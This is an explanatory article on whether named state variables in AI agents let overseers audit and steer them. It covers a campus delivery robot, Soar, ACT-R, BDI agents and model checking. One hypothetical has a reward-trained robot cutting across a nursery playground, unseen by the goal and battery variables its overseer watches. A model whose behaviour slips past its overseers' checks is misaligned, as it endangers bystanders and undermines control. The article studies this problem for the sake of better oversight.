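# Hand-specified mood, goal and drive variables in AI agents as a means of oversight

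## What is a hand-specified state variable, and when is it useful to an overseer?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions over many steps, carrying some information, called its state, from each step to the next. In some agents, the designers define part of the state in advance as a set of variables, each with a name, a definition and a place in memory. These are hand-specified state variables, and examples include a current goal, a hunger level, and a mood score between minus one and one. The agent updates them as it runs, and people can read and change their values.

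Designers have put such variables into cognitive architectures like Soar and ACT-R (general-purpose programs that model human thinking), into robots with artificial needs, and more recently into scaffolds, the ordinary programs that surround a language model and carry out its actions. The variables appeal to overseers, who want to know what an agent is doing and why, and to be able to redirect it. A labelled number is sometimes far more useful for this than the inside of a neural network, but the label alone doesn't show whether it is.

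### The agent loop

An imaginary delivery robot on a university campus stores two named variables. The battery variable is a percentage, and the goal field is a short piece of text such as "parcel 12 to the library" or "recharge". The robot repeats a loop once a second. It takes readings from a camera, a position sensor and a voltage sensor. In the write step, the program stores the voltage as a battery percentage, then sets the goal field to "recharge" if that percentage is below 20 and to the next delivery in the queue otherwise. In the read step, the robot chooses an action by looking up the goal field and steering towards the place it names.

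In symbols, with s(t) for the stored variables at step t, o(t) for the observation and a(t) for the action:

s(t+1) = U(s(t), o(t))

a(t) ~ π( · | o(t), s(t), z(t))

U is the write step. π is the policy, which maps what the agent observes and stores to what it does. The tilde means that the policy gives each possible action a probability and the agent samples one action accordingly. The last term, z(t), is everything else the agent stores.

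Published versions of the loop differ mostly in how they treat that last term. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines an agent by a policy and a memory-update function, much as above, but its policy takes the memory state as its only input. There is no z, so anything that affects the action must pass through memory. The division is less clean for language-model agents. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) makes the action depend on a standing instruction, the current observation, whatever the agent retrieves from memory, and the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) splits the agent's internal state into modules for memory, a model of the world, goals and reward, while *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) combines the goal, the accumulated context and the retrieved memory into one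 state. The boundary between the state and "everything else" is therefore partly the modeller's choice. The distinction that matters to an overseer is whether she can read and set a given part of the agent by name.

Much of what a neural network represents is not hand-specified. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the numbers those units output for a given input are its activations. Suppose the university replaces the robot's steering program with a network and trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward (here, perhaps a point for each parcel that arrives on time). The network may well learn to track how much charge is left, because a flat battery would make it miss deliveries and earn fewer points. But that information could be spread across thousands of activations, and no designer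 assigned any of them that meaning. Information stored this way is called a latent representation. An engineer who wants to read it has to find it first and then show that it represents the battery's charge.

An agent can have both kinds of state at once. A language model is a neural network whose input is a prompt, the text that a program gives it at each call. A scaffold can write "battery: 34" into the prompt, where anyone can read it, and the model will form its own activations as it processes those words. State kept outside the network is not always readable, either. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls text in the prompt fully transparent, but many agents keep their records in stores indexed by embeddings, long lists of numbers that a network computes and that mean little to a human reader.

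### Auditing and steering

An overseer can audit the robot by reading its variables to explain what the robot has just done or to predict what it will do next. She can also steer the robot by setting a variable to change what it does.

In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) define a transparent robot as one whose user can ask it for an accurate account of its capabilities, goals, progress towards them, sensory inputs and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events. They say a developer should also be able to pick out one element of the robot's plan and trace it back to the sensory input that triggered it, much as programmers step through ordinary software. The aim is partly to help people trust the robot the right amount. In their example of a health-care robot, an elderly patient who distrusts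 a working machine may miss treatment, and one who does not notice that the machine has broken may go on relying on it. Most of the difficulty is in making the account accurate, and a readable display of a wrong value would lead people to trust the robot too much or too little.

Access to the field is not enough to steer the agent, because the agent may overwrite the overseer's value. Suppose she wants the robot home and sets the battery variable to 10. On the next pass, the write step finds a value below 20 and puts "recharge" into the goal field, but it also replaces her 10 with the sensor's reading of 60. A second later the goal field holds parcel 12 again, and the robot, which had moved briefly towards its dock, resumes its trip. To steer it, she has to suspend the write step for that variable or keep setting the value. Agents that do not recompute their state from a sensor have the opposite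 problem, since a wrong value persists. Du points out that an agent's decisions shape what it stores, which in turn shapes its later decisions, so a single bad write can contaminate memory for many steps.

### Accuracy, influence and bypass

An overseer can rely on a variable most when it is accurate, it has influence and there is no bypass. A variable is accurate if its value matches the thing its name refers to. It has influence if behaviour changes when someone sets it by hand and holds all else fixed. A bypass exists if information affects the action without passing through the named variables. The delivery robot can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two, and each failure leads the overseer to make a different mistake.

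A state variable can be inaccurate and still predict what the agent will do. The table that converts this robot's battery voltage into a percentage comes from tests on new packs, and its pack is three years old. On a cold morning the variable reads 60 when the real charge would barely cover the next few hundred metres. The overseer relies on that reading to approve a trip to the far side of the campus, and the robot stops on a pedestrian crossing. She was wrong about the battery but right about the policy, because the robot behaved just as it would have with a real charge of 60 per cent. If she had only wanted to predict its next turn, the false number would have been good enough.

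A variable that is wrong about the world but still drives behaviour is a good place to begin a repair. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), a memo on when to describe machines in mental terms. He wrote that people can often correct a fault by diagnosing it as a false belief, then looking into the program only far enough to find how it represents that belief and what caused it. His example is a time-sharing system, a computer that divides its time among many users, which will not run someone's program. The system may "believe" that the user has exhausted his quota or has just had his turn. McCarthy noted that testing such guesses often takes surprisingly little knowledge of the internal workings.

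A state variable can accurately reflect an agent's behaviour without influencing it. Suppose the new steering network takes the delivery order straight from the queue, and nobody removes the old goal field. The write step still fills the field from the same queue, so the display and the robot agree day after day. Then a burst pipe closes the library road, and the overseer writes "recharge" into the goal field and holds it there. The display changes, but the robot keeps driving to the library. Months of logs in which the field matched the behaviour had strengthened her false belief that she could control the robot through it. Reading the field could not have revealed the problem, because the queue determined both the field and the behaviour. She would have had to set the field to a value that differed from the queue's and watch what the robot did.

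McCarthy gives a similar example of a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever comes to fix it. The thermostat's state is still accurate, but it no longer affects the furnace, so it is no use to someone who wants to use the thermostat to warm the room.

Whether a variable appears to influence behavior can depend on what else is held fixed. McCarthy calls an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He explains the "would have" with a function u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. When all three inputs are 1, u is 3, and if x were 2, u would be 5, provided that y and z stay the same. He then objects that y might also change if x were 2. This matters for the original robot, the one without the network,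 because its battery variable affects driving only through the goal field. If the experimenter freezes the goal field at "parcel 12" and sets the battery to 10, nothing happens. If she lets the write step run, the robot turns for its dock. Both results are correct, so a claim that a variable has or lacks influence means little until she reports what she froze and for how long. A reasonable test of the goal field would start the robot from the same hundred situations twice, once with the field held at "parcel 12" and once with it held at "recharge", and compare how often the robot ends up at the dock.

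Now suppose that the engineers fix the battery gauge and retrain the network with the goal field as an input. In testing, setting the goal to "recharge" sends the robot home every time. But the network also receives the time of day, and because its training rewarded punctuality, it has learned to cut across a nursery playground when it is running late. The overseer reads a battery of 80 and a goal of "parcel 12 to the library", and predicts that the robot will take the usual road. Both values are accurate and both variables influence the robot, but her prediction is wrong because she assumed that they fully explained its behavior. The shortcut depends on neither variable, so she cannot prevent it by setting them, except by keeping the robot at home.

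Almost every working agent has some bypass, and most of it is harmless, as when a robot swerves round a pothole without any change in its battery or goal variable. To find the harmful kind, a tester holds the named variables fixed, varies the rest (the hour, the camera image, the recent history), and watches for changes in behaviour that the overseer would care about. This is harder than testing influence, because there are only two named variables to set, but nobody can list everything else. McCarthy observed that a programmer can ignore a computer's circuits because the values of the higher-level variables completely determine what the program does. He contrasted this with ascribing beliefs to humans or goals to a society, where the higher-level description is always incomplete. A neural network with a couple of named fields attached looks much more like the human or the society than the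 computer program. Training can also lead a named variable to carry more information than its name covers, a problem that researchers call leakage.

### What a name is worth

The overseer with the dead goal field might have caught the fault sooner if the field had had a different name. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his whole discipline for using "wishful mnemonics". These are names that describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does (Paine, 2009, in a column of the same title). McDermott's examples included UNDERSTAND and GOAL. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher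 should call the loop G0034 instead, and see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

In conventional software, a program's behavior depends on the operations its code performs on a data structure, not on the structure's name. Yet a reader's confidence that a variable represents what its name suggests may come almost entirely from the name. That confidence is unsupported until someone can justify it with the name hidden. Mood variables are especially prone to this problem. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, retells McDermott's example of a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node is empty, and once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the link no longer looks like knowledge about anything.

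McDermott's researcher is guilty only "until proven innocent", and Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, set out what the proof might look like. Shoham wanted to program agents in terms of beliefs, commitments and capabilities, but he accepted McDermott's warning. If the labels were arbitrary, he wrote, a programmer could just as well swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. To justify a mental name, he asked for a precise theory of the thing named, roughly in line with common sense; a demonstration that the component obeys the theory; and a demonstration that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine. One can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that passes current whenever it believes that people want it to, but this description fails the third requirement because everyone already has a simpler explanation.

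A component's name need not fit its common-sense meaning exactly, and the fit can be close enough for one purpose but not for another. Shoham's example is a logic that computer scientists use to reason about networks of processors. In this logic a processor "knows" everything that follows from what it knows, which is true of no person. The idealisation does no harm for simple network protocols, but it makes the logic useless for cryptography, where security depends on some consequences being very hard to work out.

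On a common-sense theory, an agent with a goal acts to bring it about, tries another way when the first is blocked, and stops once the goal is met. The delivery robot with its original goal field does the first two but not the third. It heads for whichever building is written in the field, and if the library road is closed, a decent route planner lets it go another way. But if a porter carries parcel 12 to the library by hand, the robot still sets off, because nothing in its program connects the field to whether the parcel has arrived. "Destination" is therefore a more accurate name for the field. An overseer who reads it as "goal" will wrongly expect the robot to call off a pointless trip.

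Shoham's conditions answer McDermott well enough, but they are not sufficient for oversight, because they concern only the component and its theory and leave open what else affects the agent's behaviour. The goal field of the robot that crosses the playground could satisfy all of them. McCarthy comes closer to what an overseer needs, because he prefers sets of beliefs and goals that account for more of the machine's behaviour. He admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if a program stored its beliefs as explicit sentences and an entirely different set of beliefs fitted it as well or better by his own criteria. The playground robot is in roughly that position, since "be on time" explains its route better than anything in the goal field does.

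*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents a language-model agent that forecasts events and keeps a "belief state", made up of a probability and written summaries of the evidence. In the textbook version, the program first updates the belief from all the available information and then chooses an action from the belief alone. In this agent, a single call to the language model produces both the new belief and the next action from the whole running context. The paper therefore disclaims any real Bayesian inference, and describes the belief slots as something that "constrains the form of the update rather than its semantics". The format ensures that the slot contains a probability, but not that the probability is accurate or that the action depends on it. One variant of the agent keeps only the latest belief, action and observation, so the model can't bypass the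 belief by drawing on older history, though it can still draw on what it learned in training.

One of McDermott's assumptions also does not hold for language models. In the programs he had in mind, renaming a variable throughout the code did not change what the program did, so the renaming tested only how much the reader had inferred from the name. A language model, however, receives the name as a word in its prompt. Changing "mood" to "G1073" there may well change the agent's behavior, even if the number beside it stays the same, so anyone measuring the variable's influence has to vary the name and the value separately.

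## What can an inspector read in a Soar or ACT-R agent?

McDermott's renaming test works well on Soar and ACT-R, because the names that programmers choose have almost no effect on how either program runs. According to Soar's online manual, a programmer can call the objects on a table "blocks", "cubes" or "chandeliers" without affecting the program, as long as every rule uses the same word. An inspector can print every symbol and rule in such an agent, but she has to work out what a symbol stands for from what the rules do with it.

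Soar dates from the early 1980s, and researchers use it mostly to build agents, such as robots and characters in computer games. John Anderson developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly to model how people remember things and solve problems. Both programs keep a description of the current situation in working memory, keep facts in long-term memory, and store skills as if-then rules. Counting from 2 to 4 is a task small enough to follow from start to finish in each program.

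### Counting in Soar

Soar's working memory is a collection of triples, each made up of an object, an attribute and a value, as in "B1, on top of, T1". All of them connect, directly or through other triples, to a central object called the state. A counting agent needs only two facts on its state, for example that the count is 2 and the target is 4.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) divides the agent's cycle into five phases. The input phase copies new sensor readings into working memory. In the elaboration phase, all rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, for example that an object within eight inches is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, the actions the agent could take next, or rank the proposals. Once no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure selects a single operator. The rules for that operator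 then apply it by changing working memory or writing a motor command, and the output phase sends any commands to the motors.

Three rules are enough for counting. One proposes the operator "increment" when the count is below the target, one applies it by adding 1, and one halts the agent when the count equals the target. A printout at each decision would look like this:

| Decision | Count | Target | Operator selected | Effect |
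|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | increment | count becomes 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | increment | count becomes 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | none | a rule halts the agent |

An inspector who has read the rules can predict each line from the one above. She can also steer the agent by changing the target, because nothing recomputes it. If she sets it to 6, the agent counts to 6. Conclusions are harder to edit, because Soar withdraws them as soon as the facts behind them change. In the manual's main example, a program that stacks three blocks, one rule marks a block as "clear" whenever nothing is on top of it. The reliable way to stop the agent from treating block A as clear is to record another block on top of it.

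The same program shows that an agent can have a goal without a goal variable. Its task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, but nothing in working memory describes that tower. A single rule recognises the finished tower and halts the program. Programmers can instead store the goal explicitly, which the manual says has many advantages, but some goals are difficult to write down as part of the state. An inspector who read only the block-stacking agent's working memory would see a series of moves but not their purpose, and would have to find the halting rule to learn it.

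Counting never requires a choice, but three blocks on a table allow six first moves. The program proposes all six and rates them as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. A rule can also mark an operator as "best", "worst", "rejected" or "better than" another, or give it a number. Soar processes these ratings in a fixed order, and the result can surprise someone who reads them as ordinary English. For example, if one rule marks an operator as "best" and another marks a rival as better than it, Soar selects the rival. The Soar manual acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive.

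Soar reaches an impasse when the ratings don't determine which operator to select, when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can carry out the selected one. Soar then creates a substate, a new state whose goal is to resolve the impasse. Laird gives the example of a robot that has to reach a distant room and has no rule for choosing among the adjacent ones. In the substate, the robot simulates each move, rates the results by how close they bring it to its destination, and creates the missing preference. If it reaches another impasse in the substate, Soar adds another substate below the first.

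A substate records the type of impasse, the operators that Soar could not choose between, and a link to the state above, so an inspector can see which decision the robot is working on and what knowledge it lacks. But an impasse doesn't always mean that knowledge is missing. If a motor command takes several cycles, the operator stays selected and Soar creates the same kind of impasse as it would for missing knowledge, although the robot only has to wait.

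The inspector also has to look at the right time. Soar deletes the substate once the impasse is over and keeps only the results. It does store a snapshot of working memory in episodic memory after every decision, and Laird lists debugging among the uses of these snapshots. However, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that they leave out the substates. Someone who investigates the robot an hour later can replay where it went, but can't see how it compared the doors unless an engineer was logging the substates.

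### Counting in ACT-R

ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers. Each buffer holds one chunk, a small record with labelled slots. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* likens buffers to scratch-pads. The goal buffer holds the current goal, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact the agent last fetched from long-term memory. Other buffers serve vision, movement and intermediate results. Rules can test only what is in the buffers, and only one rule fires at a time.

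For counting, long-term memory contains facts such as "after 2 comes 3". *Introduction to ACT-R* (2020), a set of notes on the official tutorial, reproduces the main rule. If the goal buffer contains a number and the retrieval buffer contains a fact that begins with that number, the rule moves the goal on to the next number. A complete agent also needs a rule to start the count and one to stop it:

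| Goal buffer | Retrieval buffer | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|
| start 2, end 4 | empty | start: set number to 2, request the fact for 2 |
| number 2, end 4 | after 2 comes 3 | increment: set number to 3, request the fact for 3 |
| number 3, end 4 | after 3 comes 4 | increment: set number to 4 |
| number 4, end 4 | any | stop |

ACT-R also logs simulated time, because modellers compare its speed with people's. In one log from the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005), a model checks whether it has studied the sentence "The lawyer is in the store". ACT-R selects a rule called Find-Person at 0.000 seconds and fires it at 0.050, then selects Attend-Person. The log shows the order of events clearly, but it identifies the rules by the names their programmers chose, and these can be wishful mnemonics as easily as any other names.

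ACT-R's buffers are small enough for an inspector to read quickly, while Soar's working memory can grow without limit. But Laird notes that the small buffers lead ACT-R agents to store many intermediate results in long-term memory. Part of the agent's current work is then in a much larger store, and what the agent retrieves from it depends on numbers as well as symbols.

### The numbers behind the symbols

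*Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) describes a model that uses six rules to simulate a student adding 36 and 23. Only one rule matches at each step, so an inspector can explain what the model does from the symbols alone. The symbols are no longer enough when two rules match or two facts fit the same request.

When several rules match, ACT-R chooses by utility, a number that it stores with each rule and adjusts after every reward. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) gives the formula:

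U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth reward, and α sets how quickly the utility changes. R(n) is the reward minus the time between the rule's selection and the reward. Suppose two rules both have a utility of 5, α is 0.2, and the agent receives a reward of 10. The rule that fired three seconds earlier gets an R of 7, and its utility rises to 5.4. The one that fired eight seconds earlier gets an R of 2, and its utility falls to 4.4, even if it was the step that made success possible. A rule's utility therefore depends heavily on how soon a reward tends to follow it, so it is not purely a measure of how useful the rule is.

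ACT-R then adds random noise to the utilities before comparing them, as *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes, so the rule with 4.4 will sometimes beat the one with 5.4. An inspector who sees the first rule fire can't tell from the buffers whether the agent has learned to prefer it or it won by chance.

Whitehill describes an older version of ACT-R in which an inspector could have read the parts of a rule's value separately. The value was pG − C, where p is the probability that the rule leads to the goal, G is what the goal is worth, and C is the cost. With G at 20, a rule with p = 0.9 and C = 5 has a value of 13, and so does a riskier rule with p = 0.7 and C = 1. A utility of 13 in the later version doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an inspector worried about risk. Whitehill also complains that definitions change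 from one ACT-R publication to another without explanation, so an inspector needs to know which version produced a number before interpreting it.

Facts in long-term memory have a number too, called activation. Its main component, the base level, rises with recent and frequent use:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Each t is the time in seconds since one past use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay. The documentation of *pensyve-core 1.2.0*, a software library that uses the formula to rank stored memories, gives 0.5 as Anderson's recommended value for d. If the counting agent used the fact "after 2 comes 3" twice, 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago, the two terms are 4^−0.5 = 0.5 and 16^−0.5 = 0.25. Their sum is 0.75, so B = ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29.

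If a faulty lesson has also left "after 2 comes 4" in the agent's memory, and that fact was used only once, one second ago, its base level is ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the correct fact's −0.29. Leaving noise aside, an agent that requests the fact for 2 will retrieve the wrong one and skip a number. If the request comes twelve seconds later, the agent counts correctly, because the uses of the correct fact are then 16 and 28 seconds old, for a base level of ln 0.439 = −0.82, while the use of the wrong fact is 13 seconds old, for a base level of ln 0.277 = −1.28. The rules, the goal and both facts are identical in the two cases, so an inspector who compared only the symbols could not explain the different behaviour.

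Context also affects what the agent retrieves. ACT-R adds a term to the base level for each related item the agent is currently processing, and Soar's store of facts uses the same method, taken from ACT-R. In Laird's example, an agent that has just been dealing with money tends to retrieve the financial meaning of "bank", while one in a canoe tends to retrieve the riverside meaning.

In Anderson's theory, activation is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is about to need a fact, so a value of 0 means even odds. Whitehill objects that the ACT-R literature uses such terms without proving that the quantities match them. An inspector can safely use activation to predict which of two facts the agent will retrieve. Before using it to estimate a probability, she would have to check how often the agent needs facts with that score.

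### Data and metadata

Laird calls these numbers metadata, to distinguish them from agent data, which are the symbols in working memory, the facts and the rules. He describes a "wall" between the two. The architecture updates the metadata automatically, and the agent's rules cannot test or change them directly. An agent can rehearse a fact to raise its activation, or notice that a retrieval was slow, but none of its rules can read the activation.

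A human inspector can print a utility as easily as a goal, but the agent's own rules cannot read utilities or other metadata. If a programmer adds rules that make the agent report why it did something, those rules can mention the goal and the facts in working memory, but not the utilities that broke a tie between possible actions. Laird suggests that it might make sense to let agents read their metadata without being able to modify it.

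The data determine which rules match and which facts fit a request, and the metadata determine which of those the agent uses. In the counting agents above, the data alone determine behaviour. In an agent with many overlapping rules, the metadata could determine most choices, and an inspector who reads only working memory would not see what determined them.

Laird points out that the architecture fixes the meaning of metadata, such as a rule's utility, whereas the meaning of a symbol depends on how the agent's rules use it and can change as the agent learns. Every agent with the same version of ACT-R computes utility by the same formula, but the programmer decides what "state: incrementing" means. Still, an inspector can read a rule containing "incrementing" to see when it applies and what it does. A utility of 5.4 may summarize hundreds of rewards, and the inspector cannot recover them from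 the number. The metadata are therefore harder to read for someone who wants to know why the agent made a particular choice. Laird adds that architectures with neural or graphical representations, such as Spaun and Sigma, mix data and metadata together, so an inspector of those could not rely on this separation.

Soar lets designers limit the influence of learned numbers. It can learn numeric preferences for operators through reinforcement learning, but it uses them only when the other preferences leave a choice open. A designer can therefore write a readable rule that rejects any move towards an obstacle, and let the robot learn by trial and error which of the remaining moves is fastest. Laird argues that this makes learning quicker and safer. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), a Soar agent for aircraft uses pilots'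 responses to learn when to switch away from an unreliable sensor. An inspector can easily read the agent's options, but its preference among them depends partly on numbers learned from past flights.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

In Soar, the reward for reinforcement learning usually comes from rules that a programmer writes, such as one that gives a positive reward when a robot picks up the right object. In 2009 Marinier, Laird and Lewis published an experimental version of Soar that produced its own reward from emotional variables. They based it on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises when someone evaluates an event against their goals and expectations. Their agent scored its situation on several dimensions, including how sudden an event was and how far it helped the current goal.

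In this model an emotion is the set of scores for the present moment. A mood is a second set of values on the same dimensions, which moves gradually towards the recent emotions and fades with time. A feeling combines the two. Soar converted the feeling into a single reward, positive when things were going well for the agent's goal and negative when they were going badly, and stronger feelings gave larger rewards. (Some drive-based robots work in a similar way, and earn reward when a need such as hunger falls.)

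These are all hand-specified state variables whose definitions an inspector could look up. But when a feeling serves as a reward, it affects behaviour through learning, so its influence is easy to miss. Suppose the inspector sets the feeling to strongly positive just after the robot has bumped into a door frame. The robot's next move may not change, but Soar has now raised the numeric preference for the operator that caused the bump, so the robot will be more likely to choose it next week, long after the feeling has returned to normal. The same action also produces less reward when the agent's mood is low, so the learned preferences partly reflect the agent's mood when it tried each action.

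The standard version of Soar has no built-in reward based on appraisals. Laird still lists as an open question whether appraisals should affect an agent indirectly, as metadata, or directly, as elements in working memory. If they were in working memory, a rule could test for fear, and an inspector could find and read that rule.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Both architectures also learn new rules, so what an inspector can read changes over time. Soar's method is called chunking, and the rules it learns are called chunks, though in ACT-R a chunk is a record. When work in a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that fired to find the facts in the parent state that the result depended on. It then creates a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. When the same situation arises again, the new rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs.

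A learned rule makes the agent faster, but the inspector loses the substate, where she could watch it deliberate. She can print the rule, since it is in the same language as the handwritten ones, but she may not be able to make sense of it. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, compares two versions of the program. In version 9.4, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules, one of which covered the case where the agent subtracts 7 from 0 and has to borrow across another 0 from a 5. In version 9.6, the same agent learned 8 rules, with variables and comparisons in place of most of the digits. The inspector has far fewer rules to check, but each is more abstract, and a mistake in one would make many more sums wrong.

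Some learned rules are wrong even though the reasoning behind them was right. A programmer may mark an operator as "worst" so that the agent tries it only after everything else has failed. If that operator produces a result, the rule learned from it normally omits the condition that everything else had failed, so it may fire far too early. Soar can add the missing conditions, but this setting is off by default because it slows the program down. In other agents, part of the test for a correct answer is in the rules that rank operators, and the agent works properly only when all of those rules are loaded. An inspector who reads the rules one at a time can't rule out a bad combination, because each rule may look fine by itself, although formal verification can sometimes rule one out.

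Chunking can also keep an agent acting on a fact after someone has changed it. Suppose the Soar counting agent has no rule for adding 1 and looks up the next number in its store of facts, where someone has entered "after 3 comes 5". It reaches an impasse at 3, retrieves the fact in a substate, and sets the count to 5. Soar may then learn the rule "if the operator is increment and the count is 3, make the count 5". The developers warn that facts an agent retrieves directly into a substate do not become conditions of the new rule, and that the agent may later change those facts. If Soar has learned this rule, the agent will still count 3, 5 after the inspector corrects the entry to "after 3 comes 4". The corrected fact has no effect on the count, like the unused goal field on the delivery robot, so the inspector also has to find and delete the learned rule.

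ACT-R can develop the same fault, but more slowly. It merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other, and removes any retrieval that linked them. Whitehill's example of a merged rule is "If the goal is to add 36 and 23, then write 59". A Soar agent can use a new rule on the next occasion, whereas a merged rule in ACT-R starts with a low utility and replaces the original pair only after the agent has learned it repeatedly. This gives an inspector who checks for new rules some time to catch a bad one.

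Designers can avoid much of this by leaving chunking off, which is the default. They can also restrict it to chosen states. Soar also does not learn a rule from a substate in which it chose operators at random or by learned numbers, since the same reasoning might produce a different result next time.

### Soar's explanation tools

Soar's developers concede that their newer method of chunking makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". They wrote a tool to help, which they document in Soar's *explain*. In their example, an agent that moves blocks with a gripper learned a rule with 14 conditions and 2 actions. The rule is roughly that if the agent is trying to pick up a block, the block is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, then the gripper should move above the block.

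The tool lists the five rule firings that the new rule summarises. An inspector can open each one and see, for every condition, whether the matching fact came from an earlier firing or from the state above. Firing 30 proposed moving the gripper, and firing 31 issued the command. The inspector can switch between the general form of a rule, with its variables, and the particular blocks that matched. A page of statistics shows whether Soar detected any of the known causes of faulty rules, and another command draws the whole chain as a diagram.

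This explains where a piece of behaviour came from much better than reading the rule alone could. But Soar keeps the detailed record only on request, so an inspector who arrives after an accident may find the rule without its history. The example also involves only five firings, while the developers say that in some real-world agents a single learned rule can replace hundreds. The tool would still show the inspector each firing, but she would need a good idea of where to look.

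Debugging advice for these agents suggests that much of the work is finding the right place to look. In *Debugging guidance*, Marinier recommends making a custom button for any sequence of commands used repeatedly, and his example runs the agent for 497 decisions and then prints one object. The debugger can also halt the agent at a chosen point in the decision cycle, which matters because a proposal that exists in one phase may be gone by the next. For agents with many rules, Soar has commands that search the rules, count how often each one has fired, and report whenever a particular rule fires or withdraws its conclusions. An inspector can use them to get precise information about a large agent, but only if they already suspect a particular rule or fact.

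### Translating agents with language models

One way to test whether people can read an agent completely is to have them rewrite it in another system and see if it behaves the same way. Laird says there is no straightforward conversion between Soar and ACT-R. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried using ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o to translate a counting agent in both directions. Experts reviewed each translation, told ChatGPT what was wrong, and checked that the final version ran, preserved the logic of the task and counted correctly.

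| Direction | Attempts | Initial syntax errors | Average rounds | Success after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R to Soar | 6 | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 6 | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

These figures are hard to interpret. Seventy-two per cent of six attempts is not a whole number, so the error rate must be a share of something else, perhaps of rules. The averages are above two although every translation had succeeded after round 2, which makes sense only if they also count the first attempt. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and counting is about the simplest task available. The results show that these models needed expert help with a toy agent, but they are weak evidence of what current models could do.

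ChatGPT assigned values to the wrong slots and sometimes referred to buffers that do not exist. A program that refers to a missing buffer will probably fail when someone runs it. A value in the wrong slot is more worrying, because the agent might still count correctly while its variables no longer mean what their names suggest, so it helped that the experts checked the logic as well as the output.

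Ganeriwala and colleagues also found that anyone translating a Soar agent into ACT-R has to write extra rules to create substates, resolve impasses and compare preferences, which Soar does automatically. An inspector who has a complete printout of a Soar agent's rules and working memory therefore still needs to know how the architecture will run them.

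## What can be proved about an agent with explicit beliefs and goals?

For some agents, a computer can check every run the program allows, whereas a log covers only past runs. Most research on this kind of checking uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose main variables are beliefs, goals (the "desires") and intentions, which are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. Rao and Georgeff later gave them a precise logic, and many programming languages now use them as data structures, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes.

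### Beliefs, goals and plans

A BDI program consists mainly of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition called a guard, and a list of steps. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of a plan for the goal "eat". Its guard requires the agent to believe that it has money but no food. The agent then goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. Finally, it adds the belief that it has eaten, without checking that it did.

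As the agent runs, it turns sensor readings into beliefs and looks for a plan whose trigger matches the latest event. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) says the plan becomes an intention if the agent's beliefs also satisfy the plan's guard condition. An agent that already has food in the house can't use the shopping plan and needs a different one.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define mental terms such as belief and intention by the contents of the program. An agent believes whatever follows from its stored beliefs, and it intends something in its goal set if it has selected a plan for it. These definitions are much narrower than the everyday ones, but exact enough for a computer to test.

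### How a model checker works

Model checking is an automatic search through every state that a program can reach. In a classic puzzle, an agent has an empty 3-litre jug and an empty 5-litre jug, and wants 2 litres in the larger one. It can fill a jug, empty a jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. In whole litres, there are 4 × 6 = 24 combinations. The checker starts from two empty jugs, tries every move, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more, reaching 16 of the 24 combinations.

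The checker can now test any statement about the agent. "At least one jug is always empty or full" is true in all 16 states. "The large jug never holds exactly 2 litres" is false, and the checker returns a counterexample in which the agent fills the large jug and then pours it into the small one. "The agent always gets its 2 litres eventually" is also false, because nothing stops the agent from filling and emptying the same jug forever.

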